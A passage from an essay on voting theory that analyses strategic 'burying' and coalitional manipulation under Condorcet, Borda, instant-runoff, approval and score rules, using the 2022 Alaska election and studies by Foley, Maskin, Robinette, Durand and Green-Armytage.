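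Foley and Maskin calculate what burying could have done in Alaska in August 2022, where Begich was the Condorcet winner. In their rounded figures, 25.5 per cent of voters ranked Peltola > Begich > Palin. Suppose that 12 per cent of all voters, nearly half of that group, had voted Peltola > Palin > Begich instead. With 3, 2 and 1 points, and the remaining points split equally when a voter ranks only one candidate, the Borda totals per 100 voters are:

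| Candidate | Honest ballots | After burying |
|---|---|---|
| Begich | 211.5 | 199.5 |
| Peltola | 200.5 | 200.5 |
| Palin | 188 | 200 |

Peltola wins by half a point. Palin now beats Begich head-to-head, which creates a cycle. Black's method therefore falls back on the Borda count and also elects Peltola.

On the same figures, this would have been risky. Each further 1 per cent of voters who bury Begich adds a point to Palin's total and takes one from his. The tactic therefore works only if between 11 and 12.5 per cent take part. Above that, it elects Palin, whom these voters like least. The tactic is safer under Minimax. Peltola wins once more than 12.5 per cent bury Begich, and no larger number can elect Palin because her defeat by Peltola (49 to 45) is worse than Peltola's by Begich (46 to 43).

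Burying can't hurt A in Elections 2 and 3, because a majority ranks A first and A's opponents can't change those ballots. So Condorcet methods are most vulnerable to burying in elections like Election 1, where their defenders most want to use them, and immune to it in the two elections where critics object to the winner.

Foley and Maskin know of no evidence of widespread strategic voting in American ranked-choice elections, though they add that nobody has studied the question closely. This is only mildly reassuring, because those elections used instant-runoff voting, under which burying a rival does nothing for a voter's favourite. Instant-runoff voting is open to other tactics. In Alaska, 3 per cent of voters could have elected Begich, the Condorcet winner, by ranking him first instead of Palin, whom they preferred.

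### A tie-break that makes burying fail

Maskin and Robinette (2024), in *Election Methods and Strategic Voting*, propose a remedy. It relies on the fact that centrists' supporters usually disagree about their second choice, while voters on either wing mostly put the centrist second. In the version that Foley and Maskin recommend, the count goes as follows:

1. Voters rank the candidates, and the Condorcet winner is elected if there is one.
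2. Otherwise, each candidate gets a diversity score, which is the number of different rankings that put that candidate first. Only rankings cast by at least 5 per cent of voters count.
3. The candidate with the lowest score drops out. If there is a tie, the one with the fewest first choices goes.
4. This repeats until one of the remaining candidates beats all the others.

A ballot that ranks only one candidate counts as a separate ranking. In Alaska, Begich scores 3 and Peltola and Palin score 2 each. If 12 per cent of voters bury Begich, their new ranking raises Peltola's score to 3. Palin is then eliminated and Begich beats Peltola by 46 to 43, so the tactic fails.

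Maskin and Robinette prove that no group can gain from strategic voting under three assumptions. Every honest ranking must fit a single left-right line, some voters must hold each ranking that fits it, and all the members of a strategic group must cast the same false ballot. With three candidates, the proof is short. If a candidate on one wing is the Condorcet winner, a majority ranks that candidate first and nobody can change the result. If the centrist is the Condorcet winner, the left's supporters have two possible tactics:

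- They can keep their favourite first and bury the centrist. This raises their favourite's score, so the right-wing candidate drops out and the centrist wins the final contest.
- They can put the right-wing candidate first. This raises that candidate's score, and their own favourite drops out.

The theorem still holds if a few voters depart from the left-right pattern. Foley and Maskin report that voters' rankings were close enough to this pattern for the theorem to apply in all 100 state and federal elections with three or more candidates in Maine and Alaska. They leave open whether this would remain true after a switch to Condorcet voting.

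The other two assumptions also matter. Nobody in Election 1 ranks Purple > Blue > Red, so if Red's supporters bury Purple, all three candidates have a score of 1. Purple then drops out because it has the fewest first choices, and Red wins. If five of Purple's 25 supporters had ranked Blue second, Purple would have had a score of 2 and won. It would be hard to explain to the public why the result depended on those five voters' second choices.

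Strategic voters can also manipulate the system by splitting their ballots among different rankings. Maskin and Robinette imagine an election in which 46 per cent of voters support Bernie Sanders, 25 per cent Michael Bloomberg and 29 per cent Donald Trump, with Bloomberg as the Condorcet winner. If some of Sanders's supporters vote honestly and the rest split between two false rankings, all three candidates can have a score of 2. Bloomberg then drops out and Sanders wins. Maskin and Robinette think this would be difficult to coordinate. That is probably true for ordinary voters, but less certain for a party that can tell its supporters how to vote.

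### How often could strategy work?

The newest comparison is Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* It asks how often a group could get a result that all its members prefer by casting false ballots. In its model, a certain share of voters hold the same ranking and everyone else's ranking is random. Each rule has a threshold for that share. In a large electorate, a group can almost always gain from strategy below the threshold and almost never above it, so a lower threshold is better. With five candidates, the thresholds are:

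| Rule | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 0% |
| Minimax | 14% |
| Plurality | 23% |
| Black's method | 25% |
| Borda count | 50% |
| Anti-plurality | 100% |

Durand tested these predictions on thousands of sets of rankings derived from Netflix ratings and from 162 political elections. With five candidates, the rules' order from least to most vulnerable to strategy closely matched the theory in both, though political elections were much less vulnerable overall. Instant-runoff voting was vulnerable in fewer than 12 per cent of the Netflix cases, whatever the number of candidates. Anti-plurality, which protects B and D well, was nearly always vulnerable.

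*Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) explains this resilience with the idea of a super Condorcet winner, a candidate who has more than an equal share of first choices in the full field and in every smaller field that includes them. Instant-runoff voting always elects such a candidate, and no group of voters can prevent it. A qualifies in Elections 2 and 3. Purple doesn't qualify in Election 1 because only 25 per cent of voters rank Purple first among the three candidates.

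Durand's comparison leaves out approval and score voting. Green-Armytage includes them, using Americans' ratings of politicians from surveys between 1968 and 2008 to create imaginary elections. The percentages open to strategy were:

| Rule | 3 candidates | 6 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 3.1 | 22.1 |
| Minimax | 28.0 | 56.8 |
| Plurality | 28.9 | 69.6 |
| Borda count | 55.3 | 92.1 |
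| Approval voting | 57.8 | 88.2 |
| Score voting | 58.7 | 92.8 |

In 97 per cent of the elections vulnerable to strategic voting, voters could make the challenger win simply by ranking that candidate first and the honest winner last.

However, the figures overstate the case against approval voting. Green-Armytage assumes that honest voters approve of everyone they consider better than average, so a voter who approves only their favourite counts as strategic even though that ballot contains no false preference. The figures also weight all successful strategies equally. If A's supporters in Election 2 stop approving B and elect the Condorcet winner, this counts against approval voting as much as a strategy that elects someone most voters oppose.

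Defenders of the Condorcet criterion might use instant-runoff voting only to resolve cycles, hoping to make their method as hard to manipulate as instant-runoff voting. Durand's thesis, *Towards less manipulable voting systems* (2015), found that this hybrid resists strategy very well. But it nearly always elects the same candidate as instant-runoff voting, and it is vulnerable in the best-known kind of election where the two differ. In Election 1, Red's supporters can create a cycle by burying Purple. The instant-runoff count then eliminates Purple, and Red wins. Under the hybrid, Peltola's supporters could have defeated Begich in the same way.

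### Does it matter that A's supporters could win anyway?

Strategic voting makes the rules' results more alike in practice. Well-informed voters would often elect the Condorcet winner under approval or score voting, while under a Condorcet method they might sometimes prevent that candidate from winning. Adopting approval voting would therefore help B little if A's supporters were determined to win. B's backers would need a rule that limits the majority's power, or one of the lottery methods that give A's supporters a reason to agree.

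If A's supporters really value B at 0.9, B still offers the higher total welfare, and most of the people in Ambuehl and Bernheim's experiments would probably still think B the fairer choice. A majoritarian might argue that we should simply elect A, since A's supporters can force that result anyway. But they can do so only because there are more of them, which critics of the criterion never denied.

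Approval voting also lets A's supporters compromise without misrepresenting their preferences. If three of the 51 are willing to accept B for the sake of the other side, they can elect B by approving both candidates. Under a Condorcet method, two of them could elect B, but only by ranking B above A, whom they prefer.
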